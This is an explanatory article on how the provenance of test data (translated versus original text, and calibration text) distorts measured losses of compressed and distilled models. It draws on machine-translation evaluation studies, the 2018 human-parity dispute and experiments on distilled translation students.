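# How the origin of test data biases evaluations of compressed and distilled models

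## What test-set provenance is and how it can distort a compression result

Model compression makes a machine-learning model smaller or cheaper to run. Large language models need expensive hardware, so companies often compress them before putting them on phones or serving them to millions of people. The compressed model usually loses some quality. Engineers measure this compression loss by running the original and compressed models on the same test data and subtracting one score from the other.

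That number depends on the test data as well as the compression, especially the data's provenance: who or what wrote the text, in which language, whether anyone translated it afterwards, and what domain it comes from. Someone choosing a model cares about the loss on the deployment distribution, the inputs the model will receive in use, which a test set only approximates. Compression often damages a model unevenly, partly because most methods use sample text to decide what to keep, so the choice of test set can change the measured loss.

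### Where compression methods use sample text

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A weight (one of the learned numbers that make up the model) might go from 16 bits to 4, which leaves it only 16 possible values. Pruning removes weights, layers or other parts of the model. Engineers can do either without any data, by rounding every weight to the nearest available value or deleting the smallest weights. Most current methods instead run a small amount of sample text, the calibration data, through the original model and record its activations, the intermediate values inside the network. *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 128 samples of 2,048 tokens (word pieces) each, or about 262,000 tokens.

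Three of the methods they compare show what the sample text does. Wanda, a pruning method, gives each weight the score

$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $X_j$ collects the activations that reach it while the calibration text runs through. The weights with the lowest scores go. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, so it goes before a weight of 0.2 on an input of size 2, which scores 0.4. GPTQ, a quantization method, looks for low-precision weights $\hat{W}$ that keep $\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert_2^2$ small, in other words weights that give nearly the same layer output on the calibration text. AWQ, also for quantization, rescales weights according to the size of the activations they meet, so as to protect the ones that matter most.

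In all three, $X$ comes from the calibration text. Suppose some weights matter mainly for Swedish, and the calibration text contains no Swedish. Their inputs stay close to zero, so Wanda ranks them low, and errors in them add little to the error GPTQ minimizes. An English test set would then not show most of the damage.

Distillation takes another route to a small model. Engineers train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2026), who review 105 papers on distilled translation systems in *KD4MT*, point out that pruning and quantization usually start from a finished model, whereas distillation needs one training run for the teacher and another for the student. (In almost half of those papers the two models have the same number of parameters, so not every distilled translator is a compressed one.)

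The version that matters most for translation is sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush (2016) introduced in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. It has three steps:

1. Train a teacher on ordinary pairs of source sentences and human translations.
2. Let the teacher translate the source sentences of the training set, using beam search, a procedure that extends several candidate translations at once and keeps the most probable.
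3. Train the student on the source sentences paired with the teacher's translations.

The last step does not use the human translations. As de Gibert and colleagues note, the student's training data need not contain any, so engineers can use whatever source text they have. Distillation depends on sample data through this choice. The student learns only the teacher's translation of each sentence, and it concentrates more probability on its top choice as a result. In Kim and Rush's English–German experiments, an ordinarily trained small model gave its own top translation 0.9% of the total probability on average, while the distilled one gave its own 16.9%. Kim and Rush think this is why distillation works so well, since a small network no longer uses capacity on the whole range of possible translations. The student also inherits the teacher's weak spots. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A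 Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, list lower teacher reliability on synthetic or shifted inputs among the known difficulties. The same method works for chat models, with prompts in place of source sentences.

### One sentence pair, used in both directions

Translationese is the term for the features that set translated text apart from text written directly in a language. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) use an example from the linguist Martin Gellerstam to show how English carries over into Swedish translations. A literal translator renders "a silly thing happened" as "en fånig sak hände", keeping the English "thing", while someone writing directly in Swedish would more likely write "något fånigt hände" ("something silly happened"). Translated text also tends to be simpler, more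 explicit and more conventional. Kunz and colleagues stress that it is not necessarily bad translation. However, even simple classifiers can distinguish it from native text and identify its source language, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026).

Now suppose an English speaker wrote the sentence, a translator produced the literal Swedish, and the pair went into a test of English-to-Swedish translation. The item is source-original in that test because the input is natural English and the reference, the human translation used for scoring, is translated Swedish. Because test sets are expensive, someone then reuses the pair to test Swedish-to-English. The item is now target-original because the input is the translation and the reference is the original. A system can translate "en fånig sak hände" word by word and match the reference exactly, because the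 translator kept the English wording. Native Swedish often can't be translated this way. For example, the Swedish equivalent of having a bone to pick with someone is having an unplucked goose with them, so a word-for-word system would miss the English idiom.

Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, found no ready supply of pairs that are original on both sides, which might avoid the problem. It is unclear how anyone would produce such pairs at high quality. In some pairs, neither side is original because both were translated from a third language.

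How much it matters which side of the test set was translated also depends on the metric. BLEU (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*) measures how many of the short word sequences in a system's output also occur in human reference translations. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020, *COMET*) is a neural network that predicts from the source, the output and the reference how a person would rate the translation. Higher scores are better on both. MetricX is a neural network that predicts how many error points a professional reviewer would give, so lower is better. Its scores run from 0 to 25 in *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) dropped the upper limit and reversed the sign of the error scores for an official competition, so readers have to check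 whether higher or lower scores are better in a given table.

Riley and colleagues showed how a translated reference can distort BLEU. They built an English–French system that could produce either translated-sounding or natural-sounding French on request. On source-original test data, where the reference is a translation, the translated-sounding output scored 44.6 BLEU and the natural-sounding output 41.5. French speakers who compared the two for fluency preferred the natural version 30.7% of the time and the translated-sounding one 24.2%. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, so this is weak evidence for the natural version, but it does not support a three-point lead for the translated-sounding one. A distilled student learns from machine translations, so its output may well lean towards translationese too. If it does, a translated reference would make the student look closer to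 its teacher than readers would find it.

### The arithmetic of a mixed test set

Call the part of a test set that shares one provenance a slice. The compression loss on slice $g$ is

$$L_g = Q_{\text{teacher},g} - Q_{\text{student},g}$$

where $Q$ is the score and "teacher" also covers the original model in the case of quantization or pruning. With MetricX the two terms change places, so that a positive loss still means damage. If the metric averages over items, the loss on the whole test set is

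$$L = \sum_g w_g L_g$$

where $w_g$ is the slice's share of the items. The difference in differences between slices $a$ and $b$ is $L_a - L_b$. It says how much more the model lost on one kind of text than on the other.

The numbers below are invented. They give the scores of a teacher and two students of equal size on a 100-point metric.

| Slice | Teacher | Student A | Student B | Loss of A | Loss of B |
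|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original | 80 | 77 | 74 | 3 | 6 |
| Target-original | 90 | 82 | 88 | 8 | 2 |

With half the items in each slice, A loses 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 points and B loses 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 points, so B looks like the better choice. If 90% of the items are source-original, A loses 2.7 + 0.8 = 3.5 points and B loses 5.4 + 0.2 = 5.6, so A looks better, even though the models and their scores on each slice are unchanged. The two students tie when two thirds of the items are source-original. For a buyer whose users type original text into the system, the relevant share is well above that.

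The difference in differences (source-original minus target-original) is −5 for A and +4 for B. The ranking can reverse only if each student is ahead on at least one slice, but the two values don't need opposite signs. If A lost less than B on both slices, no reweighting could put B ahead, though it could still change the size of A's loss and therefore whether that loss stays within a fixed limit.

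Subtracting twice removes anything that raises or lowers both models' scores by the same amount. In the example, the target-original slice is ten points easier for the teacher, but that alone does not affect the result. The remaining difference may still have causes other than translation. Riley and colleagues observe that English and French newspapers cover different politics, and a small model may know less about one country's parliament. The subtraction also treats a point as equal everywhere on the scale. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that COMET differences are not comparable when they start from different base scores or come from different translation directions. A difference in differences in COMET is therefore better evidence of a pattern than of its exact size.

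Test-set provenance does not always change how systems rank. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the official German references with paraphrases meant to sound less translated, COMET scores fell sharply, but the systems stayed in almost the same order (a rank correlation of about 0.98).

The weighted sum is exact for a plain average of sentence scores, such as the human ratings that Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) split by original language in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*. It is not exact for corpus BLEU, which is

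$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that match a reference, and BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Both are computed over the entire test set. Pooling the counts before multiplying gives a different answer from averaging the slices' scores. Anyone who wants BLEU for a new mixture has to recompute it from the sentences.

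### Three separate problems

The mixture in the example was misleading because the test set was unlike deployment. Graham and colleagues give the standard case in machine translation, where people seldom ask a system to translate text that was itself translated from the target language. Translated exams for language models raise the same concern, but the direction of the error is hard to predict. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* cites evidence that translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones, while *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites an analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, in which mistranslated terms and ambiguous options caused a significant share of models' errors in Spanish. Either effect cancels out of the measured compression loss if it changes the original and compressed models' scores equally, but there is no general reason to expect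 that.

A test set may also resemble the data used for compression. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) compressed two models by four methods, using calibration text on different subjects. In all eight combinations of model and method, calibrating on mathematics questions gave the best mathematics score, and calibrating on questions about code gave the best coding score. Llama 3 8B under GPTQ, for instance, scored 36.9 in mathematics and 32.2 in coding with the mathematics text. With the code text it scored 29.8 and 39.3, so which version ranks higher depends on the test.

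In a more alarming case, *UniComp* (2026) quantized Qwen-2.5-7B with AWQ, first using the default calibration text and then using reasoning problems. The switch raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 72.2 to 73.8, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 79.6 to 54.7. An evaluator who ran only MATH-500 would have reported a small improvement. Resemblance between the calibration and test data does not explain all the results, though. When *UniComp* pruned Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, the reasoning text reduced the loss on grade-school mathematics from 39.9 points to 21.8, but it also raised the MMLU score by more than eight points, so it was probably just better calibration text for that model.

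The effect can be small. Monaco and colleagues removed a quarter of the weights from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Wanda and tried five categories of calibration text. With one method of choosing the samples, the average over eleven tests stayed between 62.3 and 62.8, and mathematics text did not give the best score in grade-school mathematics. By contrast, He and colleagues had pruned half the weights, and the choice of calibration text may matter less when fewer weights are removed. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), calibrating on code rather than general web text raised a pruned model's coding score by 60%, but the relative performance of the pruning settings under study stayed much the same. A comparison of two methods that use the same calibration text is therefore more reliable than a measurement of how much performance either one loses. If the text in deployment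 resembles the calibration text as closely as the test does, users will get the good performance measured by the test.

Leakage can spoil even a test set that matches deployment perfectly. If the training data of the teacher or the student included test items, that model may be recalling answers. Reweighting slices won't fix the comparison, so evaluators have to find and remove those items.

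## How the original language of the test text changed machine translation rankings

Machine translation researchers began to take the original language of test data seriously because of a dispute over human parity, the point at which a system translates as well as a person. Researchers were comparing a human translator with a machine, but comparing an original model with a compressed one works the same way.

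### The human parity claim of 2018

In 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the system's translations and their scores for human translations of the same text.

The test text came from WMT, an annual conference that runs a large translation competition. *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organizers had built such test sets in the preceding years. For each language pair, they had 1,500 sentences of English news translated into the other language and 1,500 sentences of news in that language translated into English. They used all 3,000 pairs to test translation in both directions. The 2017 Chinese–English set had the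 same structure but only 2,001 pairs. About half of the Chinese sentences that Microsoft's system had to translate were therefore translations from English.

Microsoft compared its system with human translators by having people produce new English translations of the entire Chinese side. For the half originally written in English, both the people and the machine were translating a text back into its original language. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) suspected in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that this half was too easy for the machine, because its Chinese text was already a translation and translators tend to simplify.

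Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked three English versions of each sentence: a human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. They read 49 news documents in order and could see the neighbouring sentences, whereas Microsoft's raters had judged isolated sentences in random order. The statistical method TrueSkill converted 6,675 pairwise judgements into a score for each version. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant. Google's scored lowest on both.

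Splitting the test set by original language does not fully explain why Toral and colleagues disagreed with Microsoft. In their evaluation, the human translation also scored significantly higher on the two halves combined (1.59 to 1.23), so the context shown to raters, the use of professional raters or the ranking method probably mattered too. On Chinese-original text, the human translation led by 1.05 among the professionals but by only 0.38 among the researchers, which was not significant. The English-original half contained only eight documents.

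The ratings that Microsoft released allow a cleaner comparison because the procedure was the same for both halves. Toral and colleagues analysed them with a regression that allowed for sentence length and for differences between individual sentences and raters. The human lead was about 5 points out of 100 on Chinese-original text, and it disappeared on English-original text. Graham and colleagues give the plain averages:

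| Slice | Distinct translations per system | Human | Microsoft's best system | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original (Chinese) | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 | +2.8 |
| Target-original (English) | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 | −3.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 | −0.5 |

The human translator scored 2.9 points higher on the target-original half than on the source-original half, while the machine scored 9.5 points higher, an increase 6.6 points larger than the human's. The test set's nearly equal mixture of the two halves happened to produce a near tie. With a different mixture, Microsoft would have reported that either the human or the machine scored higher.

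The same evaluation also included WMT's own English text. In the target-original half, that text is the original journalism. It scored 63.0, more than ten points below the machine translation, presumably because the machine translation stayed closer to the Chinese that raters were comparing it with.

The two halves contain different news stories, so translation may not be the only cause of the gap. Toral and colleagues compared equally long samples and found that the ratio of distinct words to total words was 13% higher in the Chinese-original half. That fits the idea that translators simplify, but different topics could also produce it.

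### Too few sentences to establish a tie

Graham and colleagues noticed another weakness in the evidence for parity. Microsoft had reported at least 1,827 ratings per system, but most were repeat ratings of the same translations. As the table shows, raters saw fewer than 200 distinct translations from each system. Nine people's ratings of one translation give a good estimate of its quality but no information about how the system handles other sentences.

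This matters because of statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. If parity means finding no significant difference, a test with low power makes parity easier to claim. Graham and colleagues calculated that, with 110 distinct translations, the test WMT normally uses would detect a gap like the one between the human and the strongest machine on Chinese-original text less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the conventional minimum, would take about 385 translations. The same objection applies to the human lead of 2.8 points in the first row of the table, which is based on 92 translations.

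They therefore ran the evaluation again, using only Chinese-original text. Crowd workers scored sentences in their original order, covering about 900 distinct translations per system. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also scored whole documents. The human translation led by 78.9 to 76.0, but with just over 100 documents per system, this difference was not significant. Under Microsoft's definition, the document scores alone would again have counted as parity.

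Graham and colleagues conclude only that this system had not matched human translators on this news text. They state that their result does not settle whether machine translation in general had done so.

### Other languages and years

In *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, Zhang and Toral (2019) checked whether the Chinese–English result held for other test sets. They split WMT's human ratings from 2016 to 2018, which covered 17 translation directions, by the original language of the text. In every direction and year, the best system scored lower on source-original text than on the full set, but the size of the drop varied widely. For Russian to English in 2018, it was 0.1 points on the 100-point scale. For English to Turkish in 2017, the best system scored 53.4 overall, 13.4 points lower on source-original text and 11.8 points higher on target-original text,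 a gap of about 25 points.

Part of that gap may come from the reference rather than the input. WMT's raters judged how well an output expressed the meaning of the reference translation, without seeing the source. On the target-original half, that reference was naturally written text. Microsoft's evaluation did not have this problem, because the human translation was one of the outputs being evaluated.

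Zhang and Toral also found that the effect was larger in translation directions where even the best systems performed poorly. If weaker models within one direction also benefit more from translated input, a distilled student could appear closer in quality to its teacher on the target-original half of the test set than on natural text.

The rankings changed less than the scores. Zhang and Toral compared the official ranking with the ranking on source-original text alone, using Kendall's τ, a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For German to English in 2017, τ was 0.345. But WMT groups systems into clusters when their scores do not differ significantly, and if all systems in a cluster share a rank, τ rises to 0.939. For English to Finnish in 2018, it rises from 0.303 to 0.968 in the same way. Most of the changes in rank were therefore among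 systems that WMT could not reliably separate. Discarding half of the ratings would reorder such systems even if the original language had no effect.

Individual pairs of systems could still swap order by a wide margin. In the 2018 Chinese-to-English competition, an anonymous commercial service listed as online-B scored one point higher than a system called UMD on the full test set. On source-original text, online-B led by 3.1 points (77.4 to 74.3) and ranked second, while UMD ranked ninth. On target-original text, online-B trailed by 2.7 points (78.1 to 80.8) and ranked tenth, while UMD ranked first. Both were in the leading cluster on each half, so the example doesn't prove that either system was better, but a buyer who looked only at the rankings could have chosen differently depending on the half.

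Graham and colleagues looked at all the competing systems from 2017 and 2018. Average human scores were higher on the target-original half of the test text than on the source-original half in all 16 translation directions studied, by 1.65 points (Russian to English) to 18.04 points (English to Latvian). Each rater had seen similar shares of both halves, so differences in strictness between raters cannot explain this. However, the gaps between systems were much the same on both halves. The correlation between systems' scores on the two halves was at least 0.865 in every competition except Turkish to English in 2018, where it was 0.703.

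BLEU scores were less predictable. For English to German, 98% of the systems that competed between 2015 and 2018 scored higher on the source-original half, by 6.3 points on average. For German to English, every system scored higher on the target-original half, by 10 points on average. In both directions, scores were higher on the text originally written in English. BLEU apparently depended more on something about those articles, or about how closely the German translators followed them, than on which side of the pair served as input.

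A higher BLEU score on one part of a test set therefore may not mean that part is easier. Comparing systems within the same part is safer, but the choice of part can still affect the result. In the same Turkish-to-English competition, the correlation between systems' BLEU scores on the two halves of the test set was only 0.106.

### The dispute over which half to keep

Graham and colleagues recommend excluding target-original text from future test sets because users rarely submit such input and it makes the task unrealistically easy. Zhang and Toral's results support this recommendation, at least on the human scores.

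Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, preferred to keep both halves and report them separately. APE stands for automatic post-editing, in which a second model revises the output of a translation system. They built theirs to make translated German sound more natural, in three steps:

1. Take ordinary German news sentences and translate them by machine into English and back into German.
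2. Train a model to turn the resulting German into the original sentences.
3. Run the German output of an English-to-German system through this model.

On the WMT 2016 test set, post-editing lowered the BLEU score on English-original text from 38.2 to 32.2 but raised it on German-original text from 29.9 to 35.7. (The paper's discussion calls the English-original half target-original, but English is the source language here.) On the full test set, the score fell only from 35.0 to 33.6, which looks like mild damage because the two changes of about six points mostly cancelled out.

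On the English-original half, human raters did not find the loss of quality that BLEU suggested. After post-editing, the fluency score rose slightly, from 4.49 to 4.59 out of 5, and the share of sentences without factual contradictions rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. With a stronger translation system, fluency was almost unchanged (4.64 to 4.63) and accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.2%, while BLEU fell by 5.8 points. These results suggest that post-editing left the translations about as good as before or slightly better, so a BLEU loss of six points was badly misleading.

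The translated reference is the likely cause, as in the English–French experiment by Riley and colleagues. Raters also judged these translated references slightly less fluent than the naturally written German in the other half (4.67 against 4.85).

Neither side of the dispute can offer a test with both natural input and natural references, because there is no supply of pairs that are original on both sides. Dropping target-original pairs leaves natural input but translated references, and dropping source-original pairs would do the reverse. Keeping both kinds, as WMT did, means that every average includes some translated input and some translated references.

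Problems with the reference translations are easier to work around than problems with translated input. Bilingual raters can judge an output against the source and ignore the reference. Freitag and colleagues also suggest collecting several references per sentence, which would make the wording of any single one less important. But better scoring cannot make translated input resemble the text that users will submit.

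That favours Graham's remedy for choosing a system to deploy, as long as people do the scoring. The remedy is dangerous with BLEU alone, because an evaluator who had dropped the German-original half would have seen only the six-point loss and rejected the post-editing model. Reporting results on that half as well takes no extra work if the data already exist, and a large disagreement between the two halves is a reason to have someone read the translations.

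### WMT's test sets since 2019

The WMT organizers agreed with Graham. For the 2019 competition, Barrault and colleagues report, they stopped using test sentences in both directions and gave nearly all systems only text originally written in the source language. The exceptions were French–German, where the test set used articles from both languages, and German to Czech, where the organizers joined parts of their existing English test sets, so both sides were apparently translations from English.

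The change made the input natural, but it also made every reference in the regular test sets a translation. WMT probably added to the problem Freitag's group had found by asking translators to work from scratch and to translate "as literally as possible" while still producing fluent sentences.

The organizers kept the rule about source text in later years. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the source texts for 2025 were originally in the source language, and cites work by Toral, Freitag and Graham as the reason. By then the material went well beyond news and included social media posts, fiction, school exercises and automatic transcripts of online videos.

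The 2025 organizers also selected for difficulty. For news, speech and social media, they used a neural network to estimate from the source text alone how well systems would translate each document, and kept the hardest ones. For English news they started from opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports. Harder text helps to separate strong systems, but it also makes the test less like typical use. A company that translates routine announcements would have easier text than the competing systems were given, even though neither text is itself a translation.

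On these tests, human references reached the top cluster in only six of the 15 language pairs with human evaluation. In the other nine, at least one machine did significantly better than the professional translators hired by WMT's sponsors. The quality of the human translations may have varied, since different agencies worked on different languages, and from English to Icelandic the human version still beat the best machine by 20 points. But translated input can no longer explain the cases where machines came out ahead.

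The WMT (2026) task page lists 23 language pairs, each in one direction only, so no test set needs to be reused in reverse. Unlike the 2025 findings, the page does not specify the original language of the source texts. In another change, the organizers encourage translators to post-edit machine translations when preparing references, and many language pairs will have no human reference.

In 2019 WMT had prohibited post-editing, and the old Chinese–English data give some reason for caution about allowing it. A post-edited machine translation in Graham's rerun scored 76.6, practically level with Microsoft's unedited system and well below the 80.3 of the translation that people had made from scratch. Machine drafts have improved a great deal since then, so the loss of quality may be smaller now. The official ranking also relies on human raters, who do not need a reference. However, anyone who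 later uses post-edited references to compute BLEU or COMET scores should find out which system wrote the drafts. Its wording will survive wherever the editor saw nothing to correct, which favors that system and any model trained on its output.

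## Distilled translation models scored by the original language of the test text

The original language of the test text affects the scores of compressed models as well as competition entries. Aji and Heafield (2020) report in *Fully Synthetic Data Improves Neural Machine Translation with Knowledge Distillation* that they noticed this while building small, fast translation models at the University of Edinburgh. Their distilled students scored about as well as the teacher on source-original text but lost several BLEU points on target-original text.

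### The models and their training data

Aji and Heafield built separate models to translate Turkish, Estonian and Spanish into English. They had 207,000 human-translated training pairs for Turkish but 102 million for Spanish. The teacher was a large, 781 MB Transformer, the standard neural network design for language. Most of the students used a 65 MB design called Tiny, which has narrower layers and a decoder (the part that writes the translation) with two layers instead of six.

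Engineers can supplement a small set of sentence pairs with machine-translated text in two ways. Back-translation starts from text in the target language, here English news. A machine translates it into Turkish, and the new system learns to translate that Turkish back into the original English. Forward translation starts from Turkish text, which a machine translates into English, and the new system learns to produce that translation. Sequence-level distillation is forward translation in which the teacher model produces the translations.

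Aji and Heafield use short labels for the resulting training sets:

| Label | Turkish side (input) | English side (output to learn) |
|---|---|---|
| Par | Turkish half of the human-translated pairs | English half of the same pairs |
| BT | Machine translation of English news | The original English news |
| FT(Par) | Turkish half of the human-translated pairs | Teacher's translation |
| FT(BT) | Machine translation of English news | Teacher's translation back into English |
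| FT(Mono) | Original Turkish news | Teacher's translation |

The teacher was trained on Par and BT. A student labelled FT(Par+Mono) was trained on both FT(Par) and FT(Mono). In FT(BT), news stories are translated from English into Turkish and back, so both sides are machine output, which explains the "fully synthetic" in the paper's title.

### Losses on each half of the test set

For Turkish, Aji and Heafield averaged BLEU over the WMT test sets of 2016, 2017 and 2018. The teacher scored 18.2 on source-original text, 29.6 on target-original text and 24.4 on all the text together. The table gives the losses of some of the smaller models (negative values are gains), with the percentage of the teacher's score in brackets.

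| Model | Size | Source-original loss | Target-original loss | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, not distilled | 232 MB | 0.1 (0.5%) | 0.5 (1.7%) | 0.4 (1.6%) |
| Base, distilled | 232 MB | −0.1 (−0.5%) | 1.4 (4.7%) | 0.6 (2.5%) |
| Tiny, distilled | 65 MB | −0.1 (−0.5%) | 3.0 (10.1%) | 1.7 (7.0%) |
| Tiny, distilled, 4-bit | 8 MB | 0.3 (1.6%) | 4.4 (14.9%) | 2.4 (9.8%) |
| Micro, distilled, 4-bit | 6 MB | 1.6 (8.8%) | 6.8 (23.0%) | 4.3 (17.6%) |

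The Tiny student lost 1.7 BLEU points on the pooled test set, but the loss came entirely from the target-original half, where it was almost twice as large. Someone translating text originally written in Turkish would see no loss in BLEU.

The percentages matter because one BLEU point is a bigger share of 18.2 than of 29.6. The gap between target-original and source-original text is smaller in percentages than in points, but it remains. The 4-bit Micro student lost about four times as many points on target-original text as on source-original text, and 2.6 times as large a percentage of the teacher's score.

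The other languages show the same pattern. For Estonian, the Tiny student lost 0.2 points on source-original text and 3.7 on target-original text. For Spanish, it lost 0.5 and 3.5. The Spanish test sets, from 2010 to 2012, also contain sentences first written in a third language, such as Czech, and translated into Spanish through English. The student lost about 1.1 points on those sentences, which helps bring its pooled loss down to 1.4.

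Quantization added to the imbalance. Going from 32 to 4 bits lowered the Tiny student's score by another 0.4 points on source-original text and 1.4 on target-original text. The Micro student lost a further 0.7 and 2.1 points, respectively. Aji and Heafield continued training the students at the lower precision, so these figures include any recovery from that training.

In their conclusion, Aji and Heafield say the 8 MB student lost only 0.5 BLEU, but their table lists losses of 0.3 on source-original text and 2.4 overall. The 0.5 may belong to a 10 MB student, which lost that much on source-original text. A reader who took 0.5 as the overall loss would underestimate it by almost two points.

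### Which student is better?

Two Tiny students changed places on the 2018 Turkish–English test set depending on the half:

| Model | Source-original | Target-original | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 16.1 | 32.2 | 25.0 |
| FT(Par+BT) | 14.3 | 27.8 | 21.6 |
| FT(Par+Mono) | 16.0 | 26.6 | 21.8 |

The student trained on Turkish news scored 1.7 points higher on text first written in Turkish, while the student trained on round-trip English news scored 1.2 points higher on text first written in English. The pooled difference of 0.2 points is too small to choose between them, and the pooled order was reversed on the 2016 test set (21.3 for FT(Par+BT) and 21.1 for FT(Par+Mono)). Within each half of the test data, however, the same student scored higher in all three years.

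The amount of training data does not explain this. In another experiment, Aji and Heafield trained one student on 10 million round-trip sentences and a second on 10 million Turkish news sentences. Averaged over the three years, the round-trip student was 1.6 points behind on source-original text and 1.2 ahead on target-original text, and their pooled scores were 21.8 and 21.9. A third student, trained on five million sentences of each kind, reached 22.7, so mixing the sources helped more than adding sentences from either one.

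Aji and Heafield also rescored the models with ChrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. The 2018 reversal also appeared under ChrF. Under TER, a different student again scored better on each half, but the margins were small, and with the halves combined the order was the opposite of BLEU's (0.701 for FT(Par+BT) and 0.702 for FT(Par+Mono)). On source-original text from 2017, FT(Par+BT) had the better TER, 0.722 to 0.733, which was also the opposite of the BLEU result.

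The comparison between the teacher and the best student, FT(Par+Mono+BT), is more reliable. In all three years, their chrF scores were within 0.002 of each other on source-original text, while the student scored 0.022 to 0.026 lower on target-original text. However, all three metrics use the same references, so their agreement cannot rule out that the references favor the student's style.

### Distillation, small size and extra text

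A Tiny student is smaller than its teacher, was trained on machine output, and had Turkish news in its training data that the teacher's did not include. To separate the effect of distillation from that of size, Aji and Heafield trained the Base model in the table above with and without distillation.

The difference in differences (source-original loss minus target-original loss) is −1.5 points for the distilled Base model and −0.4 for the undistilled model of the same size, so size cannot explain the 1.1-point gap. Aji and Heafield take this as confirmation that distilled models have difficulty with target-original text. But the undistilled model was trained on Par+BT, while the distilled one was trained on FT(Par+BT+Mono), which includes the Turkish news. Some of the gap may come from that extra text.

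Their results for Tiny models trained on different data help here. These are averages over the same three test sets:

| Training data of the Tiny model | Source-original loss | Target-original loss |
|---|---|---|
| Par+BT (no distillation) | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| FT(Par+BT) | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| FT(Par+Mono) | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| FT(Par+Mono+BT) | −0.1 | 3.0 |

In the first two rows, the models had the same Turkish input as the teacher. The distilled model lost 10.6% of the teacher's score on source-original text and 13.5% on target-original text, which is fairly even. The losses were 4.4% and 5.4% for Spanish, and a less balanced 6.4% and 12.6% for Estonian. The source-original loss came close to zero only when the student also learned from original source-language news.

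The main result, no loss on source-original text, is therefore partly due to the extra text given to the student. Aji and Heafield acknowledge that the teacher never saw this text, and say that separating the two effects would require a way of training the teacher on it. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer, since the student's quality is the same whatever the cause, but it matters a lot to an engineer, because distilling a model on its own training text would probably not give the same result.

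The gap may also be wider because the teacher was trained on back-translated English news. Such training tends to raise BLEU especially on target-original text, and the students may not have kept all of that gain.

### Style, content and noise

Aji and Heafield suggest that the students do well on source-original text because it resembles their training data. In both, the source sentence is original and the target sentence is a translation of it by a person or a machine. As a check, they measured the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words), which is usually lower in translated text.

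| English text | Input first written in Turkish | Input first written in English |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.151 | 0.176 |
| Teacher | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Base, not distilled | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Base, distilled | 0.158 | 0.163 |
| Tiny, distilled | 0.158 | 0.160 |

Distillation moved the output towards the human translations in the first column and away from the original English in the second, which fits the BLEU results. But the shifts are small, and Aji and Heafield found no corresponding change in text length or the mix of parts of speech, two other common signs of translated text. The ratio also describes a whole batch of text, so it cannot show which sentences sound translated. *Translationese-index* (2025) criticizes batch statistics for this reason and proposes comparing translations with one another for their degree of translationese.

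Another of Aji and Heafield's experiments counts against a simple version of the style explanation, in which the student's problem is that it never sees natural English. When they replaced FT(BT) with BT, so that the student learned from the original news stories instead of the teacher's versions, its BLEU score on target-original text fell from 26.6 to 25.6, and chrF barely changed. Aji and Heafield think that real text is harder for a small model to learn from than the teacher's output, which would make the model's limited capacity part of the cause.

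Content is another possible explanation, since FT(Mono) covers the topics of Turkish news and FT(BT) those of English news. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to separate content from style. They trained two English language models, one on English news and the other on machine translations of French news. They then took English news that people had translated into French and had a machine translate it back. The resulting text has English topics in a translated style. The language model trained on translations should predict this text better than the other model if style matters more than topic, and worse if topic matters more.

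The two language models predicted the round-trip text almost equally well. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, was 98.0 for the model trained on English news and 99.7 for the model trained on translations. On the untranslated English news, the scores were much further apart, at 101.9 and 118.7. Bogoychev and Sennrich conclude that style and topic both matter and that their effects roughly cancel out in the round-trip text.

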